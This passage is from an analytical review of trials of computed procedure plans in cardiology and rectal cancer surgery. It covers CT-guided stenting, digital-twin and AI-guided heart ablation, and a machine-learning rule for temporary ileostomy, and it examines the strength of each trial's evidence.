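Cademartiri reports that 8.1% of patients in the trial, which would be about 90 people, received drugs alone and no stent. Their results can't show which way of guiding a stent is better, so counting them makes the two groups look more alike and non-inferiority easier to show. The effect is probably small because there were so few of them.

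The trial was also open-label, so operators and patients knew which method was used. That could affect decisions about whether to treat the artery again, though it can't affect deaths much.

Operators in the CT group used advanced devices for calcium more than twice as often, in about 51 patients compared with 21. These devices crack the calcium with shock waves or grind it away so that the stent can open fully. Operators in the CT group probably used them more because the scan showed the calcium in advance and they came prepared, whereas ultrasound shows it only once the procedure is under way. It isn't clear whether the additional treatment helped, because the failure rates were almost the same. Operators in the CT group may have treated calcium they could have left alone, or the devices may have prevented some failures that would otherwise have raised that group's rate.

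P4 tested the whole CT strategy, and Cademartiri stresses that the trial doesn't show which parts were necessary. In particular, every patient needed a CT-derived FFR to enter the trial. A third group whose operators had the CT measurements but no virtual stent would have shown what the simulation added. Neither Hall nor Cademartiri says how often operators in the CT group followed the plan, so the result could reflect good plans, good improvisation by operators when the plans were wrong, or both.

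### As good as ultrasound, but how good is ultrasound?

A finding that CT guidance is about as good as ultrasound is more useful if ultrasound is better than ordinary angiography. According to *Intravascular ultrasound-guided or angiography-guided complex high-risk PCI* (Giacoppo, 2026), European guidelines recommend imaging from inside the artery for complex disease, based mostly on trials in East Asia. Two large trials published in March 2026 did not find a benefit from it.

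The American College of Cardiology's *IVUS-CHIP and OPTIMAL* (2026) describes the first, IVUS-CHIP, a European trial that randomly assigned 2,020 patients with complex coronary disease to ultrasound or angiography alone. Over a median of 19 months, target-vessel failure occurred in 13.9% of the ultrasound group and 11.1% of the angiography group. The hazard ratio, which compares failure rates over time, was 1.25 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.60). The trial therefore makes a large benefit from ultrasound very unlikely in patients like these, though it doesn't show that ultrasound is harmful. Boston Scientific, which sells ultrasound catheters, funded the trial, so commercial bias is unlikely to explain the unfavorable result.

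The second trial, OPTIMAL, covered narrowings in the left main artery, which supplies most of the heart. Ultrasound did not reduce major adverse events over nearly three years, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *IVUS CHIP and OPTIMAL Studies Probe Role of IVUS in Complex PCI* (2026). A possible reason is that operators expanded the stent further with a second balloon in almost every patient, so an image showing that a stent needed this would have changed little. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC.26 Coronary Interventional Trials* (2026) reports that they did so in 97% of patients in the ultrasound group and 96% in the angiography group.

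Other trials have found a clear benefit from ultrasound. American College of Cardiology's *DKCRUSH VIII* (2026) reports a trial of 555 patients at 24 centres in China who had a complex narrowing where an artery forks. Operators treated it with two stents, one partly crushed beneath the other. Target-vessel failure occurred in 6.0% of patients with ultrasound and 14.7% with angiography. Pooling 29 randomised trials of imaging from inside the artery, with 23,338 patients, gives a hazard ratio of 0.74 for major cardiac events (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.87) in favour of imaging. Ultrasound therefore probably helps some patients, especially when the stenting is intricate, but the size of the benefit depends on the patients and on how well operators do without it.

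None of these trials shows how much ultrasound would have helped the patients in P4, who were easier to treat. According to its registry entry, reproduced on the website Syfrah (2022), P4 excluded people with a narrowing in the left main artery, an earlier stent or bypass, a body mass index of 35 or more, or a poor-quality CT scan. Patients could have no more than two arteries treated. In the ultrasound groups, 4.6% of P4's patients had a target-vessel failure within a year, compared with 13.9% of IVUS-CHIP's over a somewhat longer period.

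If ultrasound helped P4's patients as much as the pooled trials suggest, angiography alone would have led to failure in about 4.6/0.74 = 6.2% of them. The rough confidence interval for CT guidance reaches 6.5%, so even on this favourable assumption, CT guidance might be no better than angiography. If ultrasound doesn't help such patients at all, matching it shows only that CT guidance is about as good as usual care. Showing that CT guidance is better would take a trial comparing it directly with angiography.

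The time saved also depends on what CT guidance is compared with. CT-guided procedures were 17 minutes shorter than ultrasound-guided ones, but ultrasound itself takes time. In IVUS-CHIP, procedures averaged 88.8 minutes with ultrasound and 66.2 minutes without it. P4's operators may have saved time mainly by leaving out the ultrasound. If so, most cardiologists would save little by switching to CT, because they don't use ultrasound. The 46 minutes also excludes any time spent preparing the plan beforehand.

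P4 is still good evidence that a hospital that already uses ultrasound can plan from CT in similar patients without a large increase in failures. Women made up only 21.7% of the patients, so the evidence is weaker for them. The researchers plan to follow everyone for up to five years, which will show whether the two groups' outcomes diverge later.

### Why a changed plan may not be a better one

P4 compared patients' results, but simpler studies count how often operators change their own plan after seeing the computed one. In PRECISE LAAO, teams changed the size of the heart implant in about a third of patients. Suppose a similar study of stents found that operators changed 70% of their plans after seeing a CT scan.

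That figure would show that operators took the CT information seriously, but not that they were right to. One operator might plan a 24 mm stent from the angiogram and change to 32 mm after seeing the scan. If the scan revealed plaque that the shorter stent would have missed, the change is an improvement. But calcium looks larger on CT than it is, so the scan may have made the diseased stretch look longer, and the patient may have received 8 mm of unnecessary stent. Either way, it counts as a changed plan, so a program that gave confident but wrong advice could produce the same 70%.

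How much each plan changed also matters. Changing a stent's length by 2 mm will rarely affect the patient, while deciding not to place one might. A percentage that counts both equally can be high even if most changes are trivial.

Researchers could test whether the changes help by recording the operator's first plan for every patient, then randomly choosing which operators see the CT plan. The most informative patients are those whose two plans differ, since the others would get the same treatment either way. If, among these patients, those whose operators saw the CT plan did better, then the changes helped on average.

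### The Galway trial: counting departures from the plan

A trial that the University of Galway registered in May 2026 comes close to this design. It is due to randomise 200 patients to CT-planned stenting or standard care, according to the registry entry that Syfrah (2026) reproduces. A central laboratory prepares a plan for every patient, including the stent's size, how to prepare the narrowing and the best X-ray angles, but operators in the standard-care group don't see it.

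Hiding the plan lets the researchers compare it with what operators do without it, and agreement between the two is a secondary outcome. If the plans mostly match what operators do already, following them can't make much difference. Operators in the standard group may use ultrasound but don't have to, so the trial will give a better idea than P4 of whether CT planning saves time compared with ordinary practice. Unlike P4, the trial includes patients with a narrowing in the left main artery.

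The trial's four primary outcomes are procedure time, radiation, contrast dye and how often operators depart from the plan. The researchers will count deviations from the planned steps and sort them into technical problems, clinically justified decisions and unjustified departures. They will treat an overall deviation rate above 10% as clinically relevant. None of the larger trials of computed plans described so far made adherence a primary outcome.

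If each plan has six steps and the CT group has 100 patients, there are 600 steps in all, and more than 60 deviations would exceed the threshold. Sixty-five deviations could come from one small change in each of 65 patients, or from operators abandoning the whole plan in about 11. The first pattern would suggest that one step, such as the stent length, is often slightly wrong, and the second that the plans are unsuitable for a certain kind of patient. The overall rate would be the same in both cases, so the researchers will also need to report deviations by step and by patient.

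The threshold also applies to all three kinds of deviation combined. If 60 of the 65 were sensible responses to something the scan could not show, the rate would still count as clinically relevant. The registry entry doesn't specify who will decide whether a deviation was justified. The operator has an obvious interest in calling it justified, and the laboratory that drew up the plan has the opposite interest.

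The trial excludes patients if the operator decides to treat an artery that the laboratory did not select, so the deviation rate will also miss this important kind of disagreement. It will still include smaller changes, such as using a slightly longer stent than planned. The researchers expect to finish collecting the primary outcomes in May 2028.

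## Choosing where to ablate in heart rhythm disorders

In an ablation, the cardiologist usually heats small areas of heart muscle with the tip of a catheter so that they no longer conduct electricity. The plan is a set of places to burn, which software can propose before the procedure from a scan, or during it from the electrical signals that the catheter picks up. Checking the result is harder than after placing a stent, when the cardiologist can measure within minutes whether blood flow has improved. The nearest equivalent after an ablation is to try to set off the abnormal rhythm again, but even if the cardiologist can't trigger it, it can return months later.

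### How a scar keeps a fast rhythm going

Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a dangerously fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. It often follows a heart attack, which replaces part of the muscle with scar. Dense scar doesn't conduct electricity, but strands of living muscle can survive inside it and form a slow channel through the scar. An electrical wave can pass through the channel, travel back around the scar through healthy muscle and enter the channel again, forming a loop called a re-entry circuit.

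The circuit depends on slow conduction through the channel. Suppose the loop is 120 mm long and muscle needs 250 milliseconds (ms) to recover after each beat. At a healthy speed of 0.6 metres per second, the wave would return to its starting point in 200 ms, meet muscle that was still recovering and die out. If 30 mm of the loop conducts at only 0.15 metres per second, the wave takes 200 ms to cross that stretch and 150 ms to cross the other 90 mm. It returns after 350 ms, when the muscle has recovered, and so keeps circulating about 170 times a minute.

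Burning across the isthmus, the narrow part of the channel, breaks the circuit. To find the isthmus, cardiologists prefer to trigger the tachycardia and follow the wave with a catheter, but many patients' blood pressure drops too far for this. Cardiologists can instead map the heart at a slower rhythm and burn areas where the signals look abnormal, such as ones that are broken up or arrive late.

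Ablation can work better than drugs for ventricular tachycardia (VT), but relapse is common. The American College of Cardiology's *Efficacy and Safety of Catheter Ablation vs. Antiarrhythmic Drugs For Ventricular Tachycardia* (2025) reports on VANISH2, a randomised trial in people with VT after a heart attack. Ablation as the first treatment led to fewer deaths and serious arrhythmias, counted together, than drugs did. *Personalized Heart Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in Scar-Dependent Ventricular Tachycardia* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025) cites recent large trials in which the arrhythmia returned in 31% to 48% of patients.

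### From an MRI scan to a list of targets

Natalia Trayanova's team at Johns Hopkins University builds a computer model of each patient's ventricles and searches it for circuits. Waight and colleagues, including Trayanova, describe using the method on 18 patients at a London hospital.

The patient first has an MRI scan with a contrast agent that makes scar look bright. The researchers outline the inner and outer surfaces of the heart wall, then use brightness to label each point as dense scar, healthy muscle or border zone, where scar and living muscle mix. They turn the labelled wall into a mesh of about four million points, roughly 0.4 mm apart. They then use general rules to assign the direction of the muscle fibres, because electricity travels faster along fibres than across them.

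Each kind of tissue is then assigned electrical properties. Dense scar doesn't conduct. Healthy muscle follows a standard published model of a human heart cell, and border zone conducts more slowly and takes longer to recover. Although this heart model is called a digital twin, it combines the patient's own heart and scar shape with electrical properties that are the same for everyone.

The search for circuits imitates what a cardiologist does with a catheter. The researchers stimulate the model from seven places in turn, with six regular beats followed by up to four early ones. If a wave starts to circle, they locate its isthmus and apply a virtual burn, which stops a patch with a 3.5 mm radius from conducting. They extend the burn to nearby scar or another barrier where they can, because a wave could circle an isolated burn.

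They then stimulate the altered heart again, because the first burns may have made new circuits possible. If a new circuit appears, they burn that too, and repeat until they can't trigger any more. The 18 London patients had 62 primary targets, for circuits in the original scar, and 30 secondary ones, for circuits that appeared only after virtual ablation. Six patients had no secondary targets. The primary and secondary targets together covered about a fifth of the scar.

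Finally, the team exports the targets to the navigation system, which shows the catheter's position on a 3D map of the heart. Someone has to line up the model with that map by matching landmarks such as the base of the aorta. The simulation uses ordinary physics and takes hours on a powerful computer. Waight and colleagues hope that machine learning will cut this to minutes or seconds.

### TWIN-VT: ten patients, two early episodes

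In TWIN-VT, cardiologists at Johns Hopkins used the model's targets to treat ten patients who had VT after a heart attack. *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that the FDA limited the study to ten people at one institution. At the end of the procedure, the cardiologists could not trigger VT in any of the patients, and there were no complications around the time of the procedure.

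All ten patients were free of arrhythmia more than a year after the procedure, but two had a recurrence soon after it. Associated Press' *Digital Twin of a Patient's Heart Helped Doctors Treat a Deadly Rhythm* (2026) reports that these two each had a single brief episode while healing and the other eight had none. The body of Johns Hopkins University's press release, *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial*, also mentions the two episodes, but the 100% in its headline leaves them out.

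Leaving out the two recurrences may be reasonable, because healing tissue can cause short-lived arrhythmias and rhythm trials often ignore the first few months for that reason. But epocrates' summary of the letter, *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026), adds that both recurrences resolved after therapy was adjusted, so ablation may not account for all of the improvement in those patients. Eight patients stopped their rhythm drugs, and the other two took lower doses.

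With so few patients, how successes are counted makes a big difference. The university compares its result with a 60% success rate for ordinary ablation. If the true rate with the model were also 60%, at least eight of ten patients would succeed about 17% of the time by chance, and all ten would succeed less than 1% of the time. But TWIN-VT had no control group, so the 60% comes from other patients, who may have been sicker or had worse scars. Without a control group, the study also can't support the university's claim that the procedures were faster and more accurate than traditional ones.

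In 16 of the 18 London patients, VT could not be triggered at the end of the procedure, even though the cardiologists used ordinary mapping and did not see the model's targets. This outcome therefore doesn't distinguish the model from ordinary mapping either.

TWIN-VT relied more on a computed plan than most studies do. According to the Associated Press, the cardiologists aimed only at the model's targets and did not look for their own. This tested the target list directly, but it also meant that nobody recorded where the cardiologists would have disagreed with it.

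### Predicted targets and recordings inside the heart

The London study is a better test of whether the targets are in the right places, because the operators mapped and treated all 18 patients without seeing the model's predictions. Researchers later compared the predictions with what the operators had done.

Within dense scar, signals were abnormal at 468 of 1,029 recording points (45.5%) in the areas the model predicted and at 519 of 1,611 points (32.2%) elsewhere. The model therefore did better than chance, but more than half of the points in its predicted areas had no abnormality. An operator who ablated only those areas would leave 53% of the abnormal points in dense scar untreated.

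Whether that matters depends on how many of those signals belong to a circuit. Some cardiologists try to eliminate every abnormal signal, whereas the model is based on the premise that many come from harmless bystander tissue. The comparison can't show how many belong to a circuit, because an abnormal signal is only a surrogate for one. It supports using the target list to decide where to look first, but it is too weak to justify assuming that everything off the list is safe to leave.

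The match was closer for areas where the wave slowed sharply, which are more likely to be part of a circuit. Of 26 such areas, 21 were within 5 mm of a target. That allowance is generous, because the targets were about 8 mm wide and adding 5 mm on each side more than doubles their width.

*Heart Digital Twins Predict Features of Invasive Reentrant Circuits and Ablation Lesions* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same patients, compared the predictions with actual circuits. Operators triggered 43 tachycardias and found signals from the critical part of the circuit in 16 of them. The model had predicted 13 of these 16 sites, a sensitivity of 81.3%.

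But only 21.7% of its positive predictions were right. These percentages are consistent with dividing each of the 18 hearts into 17 standard segments, or 306 in all. The model would have flagged 60 segments, of which 13 contained a critical site that the operators had found. Only three of the 246 unflagged segments contained one, but critical sites were so rare that a model that flagged nothing would have been correct for about 95% of the segments.

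Some of the 47 apparent false alarms may have been real circuits. The operators could not locate the critical site for 27 of their tachycardias, and secondary targets mark circuits that are expected to form only after the first burns. Using their own criteria, the operators burned an average of 54% of the predicted area in each patient. If follow-up showed that relapses came mostly from the rest, that would be much stronger evidence for the model than the overlap between predicted areas and abnormal signals.

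An accurate target is of little use if it appears in the wrong place on the navigation map. After alignment, the surfaces of the model and the catheter map were 3.95 mm apart on average, more than the radius of a simulated burn. The simulation also assumes that each burn goes through the full thickness of the wall, which is far from certain where the wall is thick.

Only 18 of the 37 people screened had an MRI scan good enough for the model, so the other 19 could not have had a plan. Most people with ventricular tachycardia have an implanted defibrillator, which can distort the image, although Waight and colleagues say image quality improved with practice.

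### Does the simulation add anything to the scan?

An operator could also look for channels on the MRI scan and burn those, without simulating the heart's electrical activity. *Comparison of Combined Anatomical and Functional Modelling with Purely Anatomical Assessment* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same 18 patients, using a commercial program that finds channels from the pattern of scar.

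Both methods' ablation targets covered a little under 10 cm² per patient, but less than half of the anatomical method's target area overlapped with the simulation's. The simulation identified 13 of the 16 critical sites, and the anatomical method identified eight. The simulation also detected 51% of abnormal signals, compared with 25% for the anatomical method, without more false positives. This is fairly good evidence that simulating the circuits helps identify where to ablate, though it comes from one small group of patients and from the team that developed the model.

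The case for the secondary targets, which made up about a third of the list, is weaker. Most of the critical sites and slow areas that the simulation found were at primary targets, and Waight and colleagues consider it uncertain whether the secondary ones matter for relapse. Ablating them may add burns for no benefit. But if they do matter, the simulation would be useful for finding them, because they are the targets an operator would find hardest to work out from a scan.

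All these predictions also depend on the cut-off researchers use to separate scar from muscle. The Hopkins team counts a point as dense scar if it is more than 50% as bright as the brightest tissue, and as border zone if it is between 35% and 50%. A small change in such a cut-off can open or close a channel. A team at King's College London measured this effect using CT scans, on which an old scar appears as thinning of the heart wall (Qadri, Rohrer and colleagues, 2026, *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance*).

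In one patient, counting heart wall thinner than 3 mm as scar gave two possible circuits. A cut-off of 4 mm gave eight, but 5 mm gave only one because the patches of scar merged and closed the channels between them. In some patients, moving the cut-off by 0.5 mm removed every circuit. A plan based on a single cut-off can therefore look definite even when a slightly different cut-off would have produced different circuits from the same scan.

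Qadri and colleagues deal with this by making many versions of each heart with different cut-offs. They can do so because their program finds the circuits in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, while a conventional simulation takes 24 to 48 hours on a supercomputer. For each circuit, the program calculates the electrocardiogram (ECG) it would produce and compares that with the ECG of the patient's real tachycardia. It then combines the circuits that match well into a heat map, which highlights places that repeatedly appear as an isthmus.

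In all 11 patients with VT after a heart attack, at least one simulated ECG matched the real one well, with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.92. These matches are weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because there were up to 102 versions of each patient's heart to choose from. Comparing the heat map with catheter maps and burns is a more independent test. The agreement was good in seven patients and poor in three, and the last patient had no ablation.

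The three patients with poor matches had little thinning of the heart wall, so the CT scan probably didn't show their scar. The wall was thinner than 6 mm at fewer than 10% of the points on the inner surface of their left ventricle, compared with more than 10% in the patients with good matches. Qadri and colleagues suggest not relying on the map when the figure is below 10%. They found this rule by looking back at the results, so it needs testing on new patients, but few planning programs come with any such warning.

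### InEurHeart: a CT model against ordinary mapping

InEurHeart is the main randomised trial of a scan-based plan for ablating ventricular tachycardia (VT). It compared ablation guided by a 3D model from a CT scan with conventional ablation in 113 patients at 14 centres in France, Germany, Switzerland and Austria. The French company inHEART makes the model.

The coordinating institute, IHU Liryc (2026), calls the model a digital twin, but it seems to do much less than the Hopkins one. It shows the anatomy and the scar, and AI helps build it from the scan. Sacristan, Cochet and colleagues (2025) reported an earlier study of the approach in Bordeaux, *Imaging‐Aided VT Ablation. Long‐Term Results From a Pilot Study*. They used variations in wall thickness as a stand-in for the channels that a catheter would map, so they were inferring circuits from anatomy.

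The operator may also have to do some of the planning. In *VT ablation based on CT imaging substrate visualization*, a study of 108 patients in Munich, operators studied the inHEART model before the procedure and picked out the most likely channels themselves, using the patient's ECG if they had one. In InEurHeart, the model came with primary targets, according to the registry entry in BiotechHunter's *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia*. Operators in the control group used conventional mapping and chose their own strategy.

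IHU Liryc reports these results:

| Outcome | CT-guided ablation | Conventional ablation |
|---|---|---|
| **Average procedure time (primary endpoint)** | 120 min | 149 min |
| No recurrence at one year | 77% | 67% |
| Major complications | 1.8% | 3.5% |

The trial's main finding is that procedures with a model were 29 minutes, or 19%, shorter. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia (InEurHeart)* lists procedure duration as the primary endpoint. The gain is plausible because an operator who knows where the scar is has less of the heart to explore. But the operators knew which patients had a model and decided when to stop. As in the P4 stent trial, the figure also excludes any time spent on the plan beforehand.

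The institute describes the difference in recurrence as increased effectiveness, which goes beyond the evidence. If the two groups were about equal in size, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 6 percentage points worse with CT guidance to 26 points better. The complication rates correspond to about one patient in one group and two in the other. The institute also reports 90% fewer episodes of arrhythmia with CT guidance, but a few patients with dozens of episodes each can account for most of the episodes in a group.

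In InEurHeart's control group, conventional ablation kept 67% of patients free of recurrence for a year, which also helps in judging TWIN-VT. At that rate, a group of ten patients would have eight or more successes by chance about 30% of the time.

### TAILORED-AF: marking targets during the procedure

In atrial fibrillation, waves of electricity move chaotically through the atria, the heart's upper chambers. They often start in the veins that bring blood from the lungs, so the standard treatment is to burn a ring around the mouths of these veins to isolate them from the rest of the atrium. This works less well for persistent fibrillation, with long-term success in only about half of patients, because other parts of the atria help keep the fibrillation going.

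*Artificial intelligence for individualized treatment of persistent atrial fibrillation* (Deisenhofer, Albenque and colleagues, 2025) reports TAILORED-AF, a trial of software that looks for other parts of the heart to ablate during the procedure. The program, AF-Xplorer from the French company Volta Medical, analyses signals from a multi-electrode catheter and gives the operator visual and audible alerts when it detects a pattern called dispersion.

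In dispersion, at least three neighbouring recordings show activity one after another, and together their activity fills the whole cycle. Suppose the atrium activates every 180 ms. If one electrode picks up activity from 0 to 60 ms, the next from 60 to 120 ms and the third from 120 to 180 ms, some part of that small area is always active. A wave circling there would produce this pattern. If all three electrodes picked up activity at the same time and then none, a wave was probably just passing through.

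The program combines the outputs of two machine-learning models, which learned the pattern from 275,020 labelled signals. On separate test signals, the program agreed well with the labels, with an AUC of 0.94. The median probability it gave rose with the number of experts, out of five, who saw dispersion, from 0.02 when none did to 0.42 when one did and 0.83 when all five did. The trial tested whether burning those areas helps patients.

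The researchers randomly assigned patients with persistent fibrillation to vein isolation alone or with ablation of the areas the software marked. Fifty-one operators at 26 centres in Europe and the United States performed the procedure on 370 patients. Neither the patients nor the people assessing their heart rhythm knew which treatment each patient had received. Volta Medical funded and designed the trial and employs several of the authors, though an independent company did the main analysis.

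| Outcome | With software | Vein isolation alone | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free of fibrillation at 12 months, one procedure (primary endpoint)** | 88% | 70% | <0.0001 |
| Free of any atrial arrhythmia, one procedure | 60% | 60% | 0.16 |
| Free of any atrial arrhythmia, one or two procedures | 76% | 71% | 0.07 |
| Average procedure time | 178 min | 92 min | <0.001 |
| Average time applying heat | 42 min | 20 min | <0.001 |
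| Share of left atrium ablated | 31% | 17% | <0.001 |
| Death, stroke or mini-stroke, or serious treatment-related event | 4% | 3% | not significant |

The software group did much better on the primary endpoint, but that endpoint counted only fibrillation. After one procedure, 60% of each group were free of all atrial arrhythmias. About 28% of the software group were free of fibrillation but had another arrhythmia, compared with about 10% after vein isolation alone. These other arrhythmias were mostly atrial tachycardias, fast but regular rhythms in which a single wave follows a fixed loop.

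Deisenhofer and colleagues see this as progress, since a regular circuit is easier to understand and ablate than fibrillation. Of the 50 repeat procedures in the software group, 43 were for tachycardias, and the operators stopped the tachycardia every time. After vein isolation alone, 29 of the 38 repeat procedures were for fibrillation. But a patient who still has a racing heart and needs another procedure may not feel much better off for having a simpler arrhythmia. Extra burns can also create new obstacles for a wave to circle, so the treatment may have caused some of the tachycardias.

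When a second procedure was allowed, freedom from any arrhythmia was 5 percentage points higher in the software group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial report gives a significant difference among the 269 patients without major protocol deviations, but the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio was 0.38 to 1.01, which just includes 1, or no difference.

### More burning or better-chosen burning?

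Operators in TAILORED-AF ablated much less tissue in the control group, so the trial doesn't isolate the value of the software's choice of sites. Operators in the software group burned 31% of the left atrium, compared with 17% in the control group, and applied heat for twice as long. If the fibrillation turned into a tachycardia, their instructions were to ablate that too, and any that followed, until the heart returned to a normal rhythm. Operators in the control group had to isolate the veins and could not add other lines, except to treat one common type of flutter. Burning an extra 14% of the atrium in places that an experienced operator chose without software might have reduced fibrillation just as much.

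Deisenhofer and colleagues point out that in most randomised trials, extra ablation in standard places, such as the back wall of the atrium, did not improve success rates. This is the best argument that the choice of sites, and not just the amount of ablation, mattered in TAILORED-AF. But those trials had different patients and methods, and if a trial counted any arrhythmia as a failure, it used a measure by which TAILORED-AF also showed no benefit after one procedure.

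The software also marked similar regions in most patients. Among the 150 with data for the left atrium, it found dispersion in the roof in 94%, the back wall in 86% and the front wall in 84%. These regions are large, so the exact spots within them may have differed a lot between patients. Still, a standard plan that treated all three would have covered part of what the software marked in almost everyone.

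A trial could separate the two explanations by giving both groups the same amount of extra ablation. In one group, the operator would ablate the sites the software marked, and in the other, an equal area chosen without it. If the software group still had less fibrillation, the choice of sites would be the likely reason. Comparing the software with experts who look for dispersion by eye would instead test whether the software finds better targets than they do.

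### Advance plans and live guidance

The two approaches suit different disorders. The scar from an old heart attack stays where it is, so a scan taken before the procedure can show where a circuit could form. Ablation for persistent atrial fibrillation is harder to plan from a scan. Deisenhofer and colleagues cite research in which ablating scar-like atrial tissue seen on MRI brought no clear advantage.

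Simulation may do better than the scan alone. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Digital twin technology helps reduce atrial arrhythmia recurrence after catheter ablation* (2025) describes CUVIA-PRR, a South Korean trial in which researchers simulated fibrillation in a model of each patient's atrium to choose ablation targets. Adding these targets to standard ablation improved outcomes but, as in TAILORED-AF, some of the benefit could be due to burning more tissue.

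With an advance plan, the operator can examine the targets before the procedure and prepare for any on the outer surface of the heart, which takes a different route to reach. A simulation can also test the effect of a burn before anyone makes it. AF-Xplorer can't do this, because it only classifies current signals. The Hopkins team searches for secondary circuits to anticipate problems like the tachycardias that followed ablation in TAILORED-AF, but nobody has shown that this search prevents them.

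Live guidance avoids several sources of error. It needs no assumptions about how fast the tissue conducts, because it uses signals recorded from the tissue itself. The operator marks the sites on the same map that guides the catheter, so no scan has to be aligned with that map. But the software can assess only the places the catheter has visited, and initial mapping took 31 minutes in the software group, compared with 10 in the control group.

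Live guidance is also harder to check. The five experts who labelled test signals for AF-Xplorer had practically unlimited time, but the program marks signals in less than a tenth of a second, during the procedure. An operator could disagree with a mark but would have little time to work out why. The main text of the TAILORED-AF paper doesn't report how many marked areas the operators chose not to burn, so it isn't clear whether they were exercising judgement or following the software. Qadri and colleagues recommend using their heat map alongside the catheter recordings, which would let an operator revise the plan if the two disagreed.

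## Deciding on a temporary stoma in rectal cancer surgery

In a trial of rectal cancer surgery in Wuhan, China, the computed plan was a single yes-or-no decision on whether to give the patient a temporary stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. A model estimated the patient's risk of one complication, and that estimate was to determine the surgeon's decision.

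To remove a cancer of the rectum, the last part of the bowel, surgeons often perform an anterior resection. They cut out the diseased section and join the two healthy ends, usually with staples. If the join fails to heal, stool leaks into the pelvis and can cause an abscess or a life-threatening infection. *SELective defunctioning Stoma Approach in low anterior resection for rectal cancer (SELSA)* (Rutegård, Lindsköld and colleagues, 2025) cites population-based studies in which about 10% of patients had a leak within 30 days and 20% within two years. *Optimal Treatment Strategy in Rectal Cancer Surgery* (Snijders, van Leersum and colleagues, 2015) describes a Dutch audit of 3,104 operations in which 62% of the recorded leaks needed another operation, and 5% of the patients with a leak died in hospital or within 30 days.

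### What a stoma prevents and what it costs

A temporary ileostomy keeps stool away from the join while it heals. The surgeon brings a loop of the small bowel out through the skin, upstream of the join, and usually closes it in a second operation three to six months later. Patients who need chemotherapy often wait 9 to 12 months.

The best evidence that a temporary stoma reduces symptomatic leaks is a randomised trial of 234 patients, Matthiessen, Hallböök and colleagues' *Defunctioning Stoma Reduces Symptomatic Anastomotic Leakage After Low Anterior Resection* (2007). The join leaked in 10.3% of patients with a stoma and 28% of those without. Later non-randomised studies are less clear. Xu, La and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term outcomes of low anterior resection with and without ileostomy*, found leaks in 4.7% of American patients with an ileostomy and 3.5% of those without. Surgeons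 had given ileostomies more often to patients who had radiotherapy, which raises the risk of a leak, but the researchers still found no benefit after adjusting for this and other differences.

A stoma also seems to make leaks less dangerous. *One Decade of Declining Use of Defunctioning Stomas After Rectal Cancer Surgery* (Ingwersen, van der Beek and colleagues, 2023) found that, among Dutch patients whose join leaked, 37.7% of those with a stoma needed another operation for the leak, compared with 81.1% of those without. *Diverting stomas reduce reoperation rates for anastomotic leak*, a national cohort study, also found fewer reoperations for leaks in patients with stomas, but no difference in the total number of reoperations, because these patients had more operations for other reasons.

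The stoma has its own risks. It can lose enough fluid to cause dehydration or harm the kidneys, and Snijders and colleagues cite studies in which up to 17% of patients were readmitted within two months because of it. According to the SELSA protocol, 18% to 21% of these temporary stomas are still in place after two years or have become permanent.

Whether a stoma is worthwhile therefore depends on the patient's risk of a leak. Snijders and colleagues assume that a stoma prevents 64% of leaks, as in the 2007 trial, so preventing one leak takes 1/(0.64 × risk) stomas. That is about 8 stomas for patients with a 20% risk, 31 for those with a 5% risk, and 62 for those with a 2.5% risk.

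### RTID's rule

The Wuhan system is called RTID (Risk Guided Temporary Ileostomy Decision). Its developers built the model from the records of 2,369 patients with rectal cancer, according to the trial's registry entry, which is reproduced in trials.co's *Artificial Intelligence Assists Surgeons' Decision Making* (2021). *Artificial intelligence assists surgeons' decision-making of temporary ileostomy* (2023) seems to describe the same model or a closely related one, although it reports 2,240 patients and doesn't use the name RTID.

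In the 2023 study, researchers tried five methods and preferred a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of past cases, here patients with and without a leak. In two test groups, about 15% of the patients it flagged as high-risk had a leak, compared with about 2% of those it cleared. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, when leaks are rare, a model that cleared every patient would also be right nearly every time.

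The study's summary describes the inputs as "clinical variables" without listing them. *Development and validation of an anastomotic risk score* (Rutegård, Hed Myrberg and colleagues, 2025), from a Swedish team, lists all ten candidate variables for its score. Some were anatomical, such as the tumour's height above the anus and how far it had grown into the bowel wall. Others described the patient or the treatment, such as age, diabetes and radiotherapy. The three the team kept were male sex, a body mass index above 30 and radiotherapy, none of which requires measuring anatomy on a scan.

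Under RTID's rule, a patient gets a stoma only if their predicted risk is above a threshold. Neither the trial's registry entry nor its published news summary gives this threshold, though it largely determines how many patients get a stoma. Like the threshold for ovarian tumours, it is also a value judgement, in this case about how many patients should live with a bag for each leak prevented.

The RTID trial's rule gave surgeons in the guided group no discretion, so the trial could test the model's recommendations if the surgeons followed them. The HEARTguide trial could not test a recommendation, because cardiologists saw several options and chose among them. The RTID summary doesn't report how often surgeons broke the rule. The share of patients who received a stoma may therefore be exactly the share the model flagged, or it may include some patients who received one only because their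 surgeon overrode the model.

Surgeons can have good reasons to insist on a stoma. After joining the bowel, they often test the join by pumping air into the bowel under water, and bubbles mean that it isn't sealed. Unless the model takes such findings into account, a strict rule to follow it would leave some patients without a stoma even though the join had just failed the test. The protocol for SELSA, a Scandinavian trial that also leaves out stomas in low-risk patients, handles this by randomizing patients only after the join is complete. It excludes patients who have a failed air test, heavy bleeding or more than two firings of the stapler to cut the rectum, and the surgical team then decides whether to give them a stoma.

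### The counts behind the percentages

EMJ's *Machine Learning Optimises Ileostomy Use in Rectal Cancer* summarises the trial, which Shao and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 872 patients with stage I to III cancer to RTID or to the surgeon's discretion, and analysed 750 of them. In the RTID group, 18.6% of patients received a stoma, compared with 40.5% in the surgeon's discretion group (P < 0.001). Leaks occurred in 2.4% of patients with RTID and 2.7% without it (P = 0.753).

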